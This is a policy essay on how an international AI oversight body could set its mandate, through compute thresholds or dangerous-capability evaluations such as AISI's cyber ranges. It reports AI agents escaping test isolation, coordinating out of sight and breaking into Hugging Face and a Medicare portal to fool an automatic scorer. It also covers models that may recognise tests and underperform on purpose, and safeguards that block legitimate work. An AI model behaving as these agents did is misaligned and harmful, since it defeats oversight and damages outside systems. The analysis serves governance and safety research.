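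*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), however, estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of only about 2.1 a year. It attributes 88 percent of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to improvements whose benefit depends on how much compute a developer uses. If that is right, small laboratories gain less from better algorithms than the average rates would imply, and a compute threshold would stay useful against them for longer.

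### Other evidence that the link has loosened

A training compute threshold can cover a weaker model while exempting a stronger one. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, including coding. A threshold set between the two would have covered only GPT-4.5.

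Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI spending more on post-training and less on pre-training. Developers previously used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, they learned to use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, to teach models to reason through a problem before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques can cut the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance to about a tenth. In its example, a developer spending $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million of pre-training instead of $200 million. These figures are rough, and the reduction varies from test to test.

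Epoch AI did not expect the decline to last. Post-training compute was growing so quickly that it would soon be a large share of the total, and developers would then have to increase total compute again. It therefore predicted that the next flagship model, GPT-6, would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. Even if the decline is temporary, a treaty body would have had to deal with it while it lasted.

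A model can also improve after training if its operator gives it more compute at the time of use, known as inference, so that it can work longer on each answer or make many attempts. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this could make a model trained below a threshold as capable as one trained above it. Many of these techniques stop helping after a certain point, which he considers the main limit for now. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing rules that use training-compute thresholds and found that none attached any obligation to inference compute. If Northern Compute's model passed an inspection and the company later gave it 100 times as much compute for each question, the training records would not show the change.

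Distillation further weakens the link between training compute and dangerous capability. A developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, giving it much of the large model's ability for a fraction of the compute. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) works out when this is a better use of compute than ordinary training, and warns that small, powerful models also reduce the resources that bad actors need. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports that in models of up to 14 billion parameters, distillation typically outperforms reinforcement learning and costs substantially less. The small model's training run might fall far below any treaty's threshold, even though it depended on the large model. Epoch AI raises a similar question about synthetic data, whether the small model's total should include the compute that went into the large one, and leaves it open. If it should, a threshold would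 cover many small models that an inspector could hardly trace to the large models used to train them.

Finally, new capabilities reach the public quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* compares the leading models with open ones small enough to run on a personal computer, and concludes that frontier capabilities will probably be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. An inspectorate that detected a dangerous capability in the first large model to have it might have only months to act before anyone could download a model with a similar capability.

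### Compute as a first filter

Much of this evidence counts against using compute alone to decide whether a model is dangerous, but Heim and Koessler defend it only as an initial filter. A filter can flag some harmless models for further review, and it can still be useful if it misses a few dangerous ones, as long as other checks exist.

The best reason to filter by training compute is that the alternatives are worse. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart settle for restricting large training runs because nobody understands the dangers well enough to ban dangerous development directly. The 2025 draft agreement restricts them for much the same reason. This approach exempts people who are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, such as someone with a home computer, before inspectors have to assess what any model can do.

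Falling costs also affect the spread of a capability more than its first appearance. The companies with the most chips generally have good algorithms too, and the largest training runs keep growing, so a dangerous new ability is likely, though not certain, to appear first in a model trained with a great deal of compute. A threshold near the frontier would let inspectors examine that model before others copied it, and insist that its developer protect the weights. Distillation makes this first examination more valuable because it may pass the large model's abilities on to smaller ones.

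This defence is fairly convincing for a body meant to warn governments. It is much weaker for one meant to stop a capability from ever reaching criminals or small states, because the compute needed for that capability will keep falling after the warning.

### What the repairs would cost

The most common fix is to combine compute thresholds with other checks. According to *Beyond Training*, even scholars who favour thresholds accept that regulators also need capability evaluations and monitoring after release. An inspectorate that only counts chips can stay small and avoid seeing most trade secrets, but one that also tests models needs scientists, access to those models and agreed criteria for what makes a capability dangerous.

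Updating the threshold on a schedule seems easier, but governments would first have to agree whether to raise or lower it. Belfield would raise it to follow the frontier, and Erben and colleagues, whose advice Ansari cites, recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26. A 2025 plan by Miotti and co-authors would ban training only above 10^27, a thousand times Miotti's earlier cap. A body that wants to keep a particular capability under control must instead lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. Starting from 10^26, the threshold would reach 10^24 in just over four years if efficiency tripled each year, or in about two and a half years if it increased sixfold each year.

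Each reduction in the threshold would subject more companies and smaller buildings to inspection. Inspectors would have to check roughly ten times as many chips to catch a training run a tenth the size, and satellites would become less useful. A body allowed to lower its own threshold could also extend its authority to thousands of firms without a new treaty, and states that had agreed to inspections of five companies might reasonably object.

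Thresholds could also account for inference. Ord suggests covering every model pre-trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, plus smaller ones, perhaps from 10^24, whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy computation during use. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute, which it describes as imperfect. Ord's version would require inspectors to know how a developer post-trained its model. A formula that counts inference would also require them to monitor the model's use for as long as it was in service. A security inspectorate would then have records of how much computation Fairhire used to screen job applicants, though not necessarily of anything else about the screening.

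The last fix is to limit the number of chips in the world. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include caps on chip production. Caps would make verification easier, because if no new chips can reach hidden sites, inspectors need to search for old ones only when the agreement begins. Koopmanschap and Barten think production could stop altogether in the worst case, because so few factories are involved. But they do not examine the legal and commercial obstacles, and their analysis leaves out consumer graphics chips, which may become more useful as developers learn to train models across scattered machines.

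A cap would not stop algorithms from improving either. With efficiency tripling each year, a fixed stock of chips could do after two years what would have taken nine times as many chips at the start. To offset this, the cap would have to fall, or chips would have to wear out faster than algorithms improved. Meanwhile, the body would decide how much computing power hospitals, weather forecasters and companies like Fairhire could buy. It would have more influence over Fairhire's costs than any national regulator, even if it never questioned the company.

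## Tests of dangerous capabilities as the boundary

A treaty could give the international body authority over any model with a listed dangerous capability, regardless of the model's size or training compute. Altman preferred roughly this approach at the Senate hearing in May 2023. The body would probably still use compute to choose which models to test, since nobody could test every model, but its authority would depend on capability evaluations.

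### One evaluation from start to finish

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, tests the most advanced models, often before their release. One of its tests, The Last Ones, concerns an attacker who has got into a company's computer network and wants to control all of it. Skilled criminals can already do this, but the worry is that a model could do it for people without the skill, or in many more places at once.

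AISI built a simulated company network, known as a cyber range, and divided an attack on it into 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. It estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. AISI also sets shorter exercises in which a model exploits a weakness to find a hidden piece of text, but these test each skill separately, whereas a real attacker has to combine dozens of steps across several machines.

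In April 2026, AISI ran the test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The testers connected the model to the simulated network, told it to attack, and let it process up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) in each attempt. Testers can run a test like this without access to the model's weights or training data, but they need a version of the model that will obey an instruction to attack, which a public version may refuse.

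Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done in any attempt. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once given access. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI would not say whether the model could break into well-defended systems.

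AISI could stop there, but an international body would have to decide whether the model had crossed a threshold. Suppose a treaty covered any model able to take over a small company network without human help. Three successes in ten attempts might be enough, because an attacker can try again. At that rate, an attacker making five independent attempts would have about an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once. But with only ten attempts, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 percent. The treaty would need to specify the number of attempts, the token budget and the pass mark, or two testers could reach different verdicts from similar results.

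A treaty would also have to specify how often to repeat the test. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the rise could be due to chance. However, the newer version also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. A treaty that required only one test per model would miss improvements like this, because Anthropic changed the model without renaming it.

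### How quickly a test goes out of date

AISI next built a series of harder ranges, the hardest being Zero Energy. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Zero Energy has three separately managed sections, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automatic protection on individual machines. The model has to gain control of the research section. AISI had planted a route in earlier ranges but did not plant one in this range.

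AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a cybersecurity test, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

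AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). Better tools, a larger budget or a human helper could have improved them. But the test was easier than AISI had intended, because an error in a router's settings let the models reach protected internal services from the start. The network had no human defenders, and AISI had switched off a group of Windows security features that worked badly in the simulation. The results therefore show the least the models can do on this network, but are a much weaker guide to how they would do against a real company with a security team.

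Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves.

Passing a test like Zero Energy shows that a model has an ability under stated conditions. Failing shows much less, because the tester may have given the model too few tokens or poor tools. An international body could therefore use such tests more safely to bring a model under its authority than to clear one. It would also need staff who do little but write new tests, because existing ones become too easy as models improve. AISI's shorter cyber tasks had also become too easy by May, when Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest ones every time, even with a deliberately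 small token budget.

### Thresholds that developers set and judge themselves

AISI reports what models can do, but the best-known declarations that a model has crossed a threshold come from developers. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* found in November 2026 that much of the testing still took place inside the companies.

OpenAI judges its models under its Preparedness Framework, whose highest level for cyberattack capability is Critical. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many strongly protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on strongly protected targets when given only a general goal.

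OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. *Path to Astra* (2026) named it OpenAI's first Critical model on 1 September. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some answers had been in the training data, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two unknown flaws during the test. In sessions led by experts, it also built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

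None of these scores translates directly into the Critical level. A browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, so people at OpenAI had to judge that the evidence was enough. Irregular, an outside testing company, reached a more reserved conclusion. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI and Irregular may both be right, since they may have used different targets and meant different things by "hardened". A treaty that copied OpenAI's definition would have the same ambiguity, and a government whose leading company faced restrictions would have a strong reason to exploit it.

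Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. The table sets them beside OpenAI's Critical level.

| Threshold | What the model must be able to do | Developer's verdicts in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, without human help | GPT-6 Astra meets it |
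| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 as meeting it |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace the rare expertise needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon | Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 do not meet it |

Anthropic said in July that it "treats" Opus 5 as having a dangerous capability, and it later gave Sonnet 5.5 the same protections against chemical and biological misuse. A developer can sensibly take such precautions without proving that a model has the capability, but an international body that imposed trade penalties without that proof would face an immediate challenge.

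The CB-2 verdicts have been close. Anthropic's account of Mythos 5, reproduced in *Claude Fable 5*, calls the decision "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and says that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. For Mythos 5.1, the *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably falls short of CB-2. But the reviewers found that the verdict rested heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. For one automated test, they estimated that the human participants had received two to ten times as many resources as the model. They also criticised Anthropic for not asking outsiders to check the chemical and biological results before release.

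The thresholds can change. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold once referred to helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic then rewrote it to require that a model be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and it may be one, although the new wording sounds harder to meet.

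Self-assessment doesn't always favour the developer. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. But a rival government would have to take the company's word for the result, and developers don't define their levels on a common scale. If Northern Compute, the hypothetical developer, adopted its own version of CB-2, its finding that a model didn't meet the threshold might mean something quite different from the same finding by Anthropic.

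### Why a verdict on risk needs more than a capability test

OpenAI released Astra two days after calling it Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) presents the two decisions as consistent because the company had also strengthened its protections. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick its models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Additional software monitors for misuse, and only selected users get the most advanced cyber functions.

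Anthropic's release of one model under two names illustrates the distinction between what a model can do and whether it is safe to release. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. A test of the underlying model would give both the same score. Judging whether each was safe to release would also require examining the safeguards, and the answers might differ.

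An international body could report only whether a model has a listed capability and whether its developer protects the weights from theft, leaving national regulators to decide on what terms the developer could sell the model. It makes sense to test the model without its safeguards, because a thief could remove many of them anyway. This approach would keep the body fairly close to security verification, but it would do little about misuse of a model that a lenient regulator had allowed onto the market.

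If the treaty instead made release depend on adequate safeguards, the body would have to decide what "adequate" meant. That is a safety assessment, and it would affect ordinary customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI warned Astra's protections might wrongly stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. If Fairhire, the hypothetical seller of hiring software, built its product on Astra, a rule meant to prevent cyberattacks could stop it from screening job applicants. An inspector who demanded stricter monitoring would reduce the risk of an attack but make Fairhire's product less reliable.

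Anthropic divides its publications in a similar way. It uses its system cards to assess capabilities that could be dangerous as well as beneficial. It also publishes a separate risk report, planned for every three to six months, that covers more than the models' properties. To judge risk, an international body would need most of the information that goes into both.

### Tests that a model might recognise

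An evaluation can also be misleading if the model recognises it as a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Such a model might behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly on a task where success would lead to restrictions.

One of OpenAI's tests shows why this is hard to rule out. The company gave models very difficult hacking tasks and left tempting ways to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. The obvious explanation is that OpenAI had trained Astra to stay within its limits, as the company says, but a model that recognised the trap would get the same score.

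This problem affects the two kinds of test unequally. A model cannot fake success on Zero Energy, because it either gains control of the network or doesn't, so a model's ability to recognise tests mainly casts doubt on low capability scores and good behaviour. To investigate a suspicious failure, testers might want to read the model's reasoning, examine its internal workings or train it further to see whether a hidden ability appears. Each of these requires much deeper access than The Last Ones did, and increases the risk that inspectors will leak a developer's secrets.

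Testing can also be dangerous. In 2026, some agents escaped their tests and broke into outside systems. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access. An international inspectorate would need at least that much isolation, which probably means using its own secure computers or a sealed part of the developer's system.

### National institutes narrow their work

Two governments have already moved their testing bodies towards security. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). It told the institute to concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and not to focus on bias or freedom of speech. That June, the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which concentrates on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological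 and chemical weapons.

The American change clearly narrowed the institute's scope. When the two institutes agreed to cooperate in April 2024, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said they would work on "the full spectrum of risks", to society as well as to national security. IT Pro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*, which quotes her, also reports criticism that the British institute concentrated on long-term threats and neglected immediate ones. The British institute's new name therefore confirmed a priority it already had. Its definition of security is still wider than the one most treaty proposals use, because it covers crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, which national police and regulators normally handle.

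These bodies offer some evidence that governments can separate security testing from the regulation of everyday harms. But they do research and testing, and a government can limit that work to a few subjects without deciding who will regulate the rest. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, would like AISI to help build a market of private firms that check AI systems. They acknowledge that this would go beyond AISI's present remit as a security research body and would need a political decision.

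Cooperation between institutes has been modest. Under the April 2024 agreement, the British and American institutes planned at least one joint test of a publicly available model. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to new models before and after release, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart on safety feedback to the companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) noted that the agreements were not legally binding.

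A wider network of national institutes has since run its own joint tests. Its July 2025 exercise examined AI agents' cyber skills and whether the agents leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud. Such exercises help institutes agree on testing methods, which any international body would need. However, participation is voluntary, and no member has to accept another's conclusions.

### The dispute over British access

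AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it relies on the companies' goodwill. In September 2026 it became clear that AISI's access also depended on the White House, because the Trump administration had asked American developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported on 25 September that AISI would not receive new models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and that Anthropic had declined twice within a month to submit a model.

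Accounts of the earlier refusal differ. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the White House request. A Bloomberg article, which NDTV Profit carried as *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, says Anthropic gave AISI no explanation.

The administration reversed its position in October, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Reuters reported the reversal on 12 October in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), and Narayan confirmed it in a speech that day. The interruption had lasted 17 days. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome."

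The interruption was short, and the United States may have wanted only to test its own companies' models first. But AISI's security-only remit did not protect its access, and neither did its good technical reputation or Britain's close alliance with the United States. An international body would need a treaty right to test models before release, and the United States would have to grant that right to inspectors from countries it trusts much less than Britain.

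### Few national rules to build on

A treaty based on capabilities would also have few national laws to draw on. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined the rules of the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions, including Britain, Japan, India and Brazil. None hosts a frontier developer. The survey, a working paper with data up to 30 July 2026, leaves out defence and national security rules because governments often don't publish them.

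Schwab and colleagues sort prohibitions by what they target. Capability prohibitions cover what a system can do, regardless of who uses it or how. Use prohibitions cover particular applications, and outcome prohibitions cover harmful results. They found that prohibitions address what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. As a result, enforcement usually has to wait until someone has misused the system, whereas a capability prohibition would require tests in advance.

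Nearly all the evaluation bodies in the survey lack the power to act on their findings, and only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law. Outside the European Union, none of the jurisdictions legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

This pattern is understandable, because a legislature can forbid fraud without knowing how a model works, and a country with no frontier developer has little chance of inspecting a model before its release. An international body could give such countries test results that they cannot obtain alone, which might persuade them to join. But Schwab and colleagues argue that states can close many of the gaps at home before they agree internationally on which capabilities to prohibit. Until states close those gaps, many national regulators would have no legal power to restrict a model that an international body found had crossed a threshold.

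## Critics who doubt that catastrophic risk can be separated from ordinary safety

Compute thresholds and capability tests are both meant to mark where an international body's work should end and a national regulator's should begin. Since 2023, several critics have doubted that any such boundary will hold, however good the measurements. Both sides argued mostly from hypothetical cases until June and July 2026, when OpenAI's agents (models that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision) broke into an Australian government website and an American company's systems.

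### The two break-ins

The larger break-in happened during a test of how well several OpenAI models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI gave the models fewer safeguards than its public products have, but intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got around both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The model mainly responsible was for internal research only and was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

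OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face caught and contained the attack. The Record reported that Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not know either. The next day it contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its data, and it did not find the evidence against its own agents until 20 July.

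OpenAI then let Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigate at the company for six days on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 that went on to join the attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The agents had already worked out how to produce the test's answers. The most common motive for joining, according to their written reasoning, was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting those answers as legitimate. OpenAI later found that its scorer did not make the check they were trying to evade, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

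The Australian break-in was much smaller. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and read some non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for public tip-offs. Nobody at the agency noticed the email until the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

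Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He called the breach "not super sophisticated", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that he also agreed Australia might not have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents.

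### The same failure at different scales

One objection is that an inspector cannot sort failures into catastrophic and ordinary ones in advance, because an agent that ignores a restriction to finish its task may do trivial or great damage depending on what it reaches. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published in June 2025, comes close to this objection. It argues that policies designed around nuclear weapons fit AI poorly because AI is a general-purpose technology whose value comes in degrees, and it favors rules for particular sectors instead.

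People who had to respond to the 2026 incidents have made similar points, though not to argue against an international body. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the direct effects of the Medicare breach were minor but a failure elsewhere might be more serious, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that a more capable group of agents with "a similar level of misalignment could have caused catastrophic damage" in July. Misalignment means acting against the developer's intentions. In the same essay, quoted by Common Dreams, he worried that such a group could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

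Defining the mandate as "security" also leaves its limits unclear. The AI Incident Database lists the Medicare breach alongside an alleged phishing campaign, possibly written with AI, that impersonated Services Australia. A security agency could reasonably claim both cases, although phishing is ordinary fraud.

Still, the two incidents partly support the other side. If an inspector in June could have examined only one of OpenAI's projects, a test of cyberattacks would have been an obvious choice, unlike a study of medical spending, and the test did more damage. Two cases are too few to show that inspectors would usually choose so well, and Ho and colleagues warned in 2023 that deciding which AI tools belonged under international control would be hard. But a body could choose sensibly where to inspect without predicting every failure.

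The line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology was not obvious at first either. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons involved opposing views of where that line lay. States set the thresholds through political, legal and technical negotiations, and adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones available.

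A legal line can be useful even if it does not match a natural division. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour does not separate safe driving from dangerous driving, but drivers can follow it and police can enforce it. The harm from drawing the line between catastrophic risk and ordinary safety badly depends on who handles the cases that the international body refuses. A competent national regulator can deal with a case that was wrongly refused, but in a country without one, nobody will. The objection is therefore strongest where national regulation is weak.

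### No uranium to count

In June 2023, a month after OpenAI's post, the security researchers Afina and Lewis (2023) argued in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, a comment for the British institute Chatham House, that verification like the IAEA's would not work for AI. They point out that nobody can build a nuclear weapon without special materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and that inspectors can detect even tiny traces of them. AI, they argue, has no equivalent because it is mostly software.

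Defenders of verification answer that inspectors can count chips instead. Peace Research Center Prague, for example, considers computing power AI's most tangible component. The European Leadership Network, a security think tank, argues that nuclear-era verification tools should be adapted for AI, even if nobody can copy the nuclear model exactly.

This is a fairly good answer to Afina and Lewis on large training runs, although better algorithms make the measure less reliable every year. It is a much weaker answer on the incidents of 2026, because nothing in either case suggests that OpenAI had hidden a data centre or trained a model in secret. An inspector could have counted every chip and found the records correct while the agents were still exchanging messages.

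A different physical measurement, of network traffic, might have helped. Inspectors could meter the network of an isolated test facility without needing to see what the agents were writing, and treat unexpected traffic to the outside world as a warning sign, like a broken seal in a nuclear plant. But OpenAI's test systems had some legitimate connections, so inspectors would have needed to know which traffic to expect, and agents skilled at cyberattack might have learned to imitate it.

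Afina and Lewis would rather borrow from other fields, and suggest that a body like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could oversee AI products through staged launches, audits and risk assessments. A regulator that acted only at release would have missed both break-ins, because the agents ran on models that OpenAI had not released. A regulator more like the FDA might have done better, since the FDA also controls trials of new drugs on people.

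Because AI changes quickly, they also recommend as a model the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency whose members regularly revise its radio regulations at a world conference. This arrangement also gives defenders of a narrow body a reply, since a treaty could have its members revise the list of covered matters at fixed intervals. The intervals would have to be short, or a board would need power to act between conferences, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face two months after leaving their first message for one another on 12 May.

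### Catastrophe and everyday practice

Developers control dangerous models mostly through routine work. They test the models, monitor them, fix weaknesses and make sure warnings reach someone who can act on them. If an international body leaves all of this work to national regulators because it looks like ordinary safety, the body may check too little to prevent a catastrophe.

OpenAI's account of July is good evidence for this objection. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, one of the company's teams noticed an agent using the message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage in the company's research infrastructure. The leaders handling the response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests after staff repaired the system. A report that reached the right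 person in June might have prevented the whole incident, and most organisations need that kind of reporting whether or not they have a dangerous model.

Some of the causes lay in training. OpenAI found that during one training run, agents increasingly probed the limits of their tools and looked for hidden files, and that training reinforced this behaviour. The tests also contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible. Teaching a model to stop when it cannot finish a task is useful in almost any product, including one that ranks job applicants.

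OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* groups its remedies under four headings: security and containment, monitoring, alignment, and incident response. A company whose worst fear was a leak of customer data would need most of the same measures.

The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to find out in future cases whether misbehaviour comes from particular training runs and whether the developer's countermeasures would address the root causes. A full investigation could take weeks or months. An inspectorate with authority only to measure compute could not carry one out, though METR is not arguing against a narrow international body.

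A body can still examine everyday practice for a narrow purpose. IAEA inspectors read a plant's routine accounts of its nuclear material because errors may conceal a diversion, but they do not advise the owner on its finances. An inspector of AI developers could similarly read incident logs to check whether dangerous models stay contained, and ignore an entry about a chatbot that insulted a customer. National regulators could still set the general rules on testing and reporting.

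Work by Wijk and colleagues suggests that three people can learn a lot about a security failure in six days without regulating the company. But they needed sensitive material, including about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI also limited their analysis to 7 to 13 July, which excluded the warnings of May and June and the following week, when the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. A treaty body would need the right to choose the dates it examines, and states might find that harder to accept than a count of chips.

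It would also need money. After the attack, OpenAI began reviewing about 50 petabytes of records for other incidents, using around 7,000 processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The IAEA's regular safeguards budget in 2015 was about 360,000 euros a day for the whole world. On a similar budget, an international body could not do this kind of review for several developers, so it would have to rely on the companies' own searches and check samples of them. This reply therefore keeps the body's purpose narrow, but the inspectorate would be larger and more intrusive than the one that made a narrow mandate attractive.

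### Present harms and the countries that bear them

Afina and Lewis also objected that hypothetical catastrophes were drawing attention away from existing harms, especially to ethnic minorities, people in developing countries and other vulnerable groups. In the title of his essay for a later Chatham House collection (Krasodomski, Jones and colleagues, 2024), Arthur Gwagwa states that AI systems must embed the values of the historically oppressed. In September 2026, according to Common Dreams, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked states and companies to base their governance of frontier models on international human rights law. Human rights law would be a much broader basis than catastrophic risk and could cover discrimination as well as cyberattacks.

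Defenders can reply that governments may accept a narrow body but refuse a broad one. Stewart (2023) argues against the nuclear model in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, but his reading of nuclear history gives this reply some support. He concludes that states act together only after they agree that a global threat is credible and agree on how to define it. Such agreement should be easier to reach for a short list of dangers.

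In June 2023, Stewart thought that nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world, and Afina and Lewis found "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face has since provided good evidence of a serious cyber risk, but much weaker evidence of a risk of human extinction. OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" and accepts that capable agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. Even so, the attack may not produce an agreement quickly. The first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to build, and Röhrlich considers it too simple to think that the shock of Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

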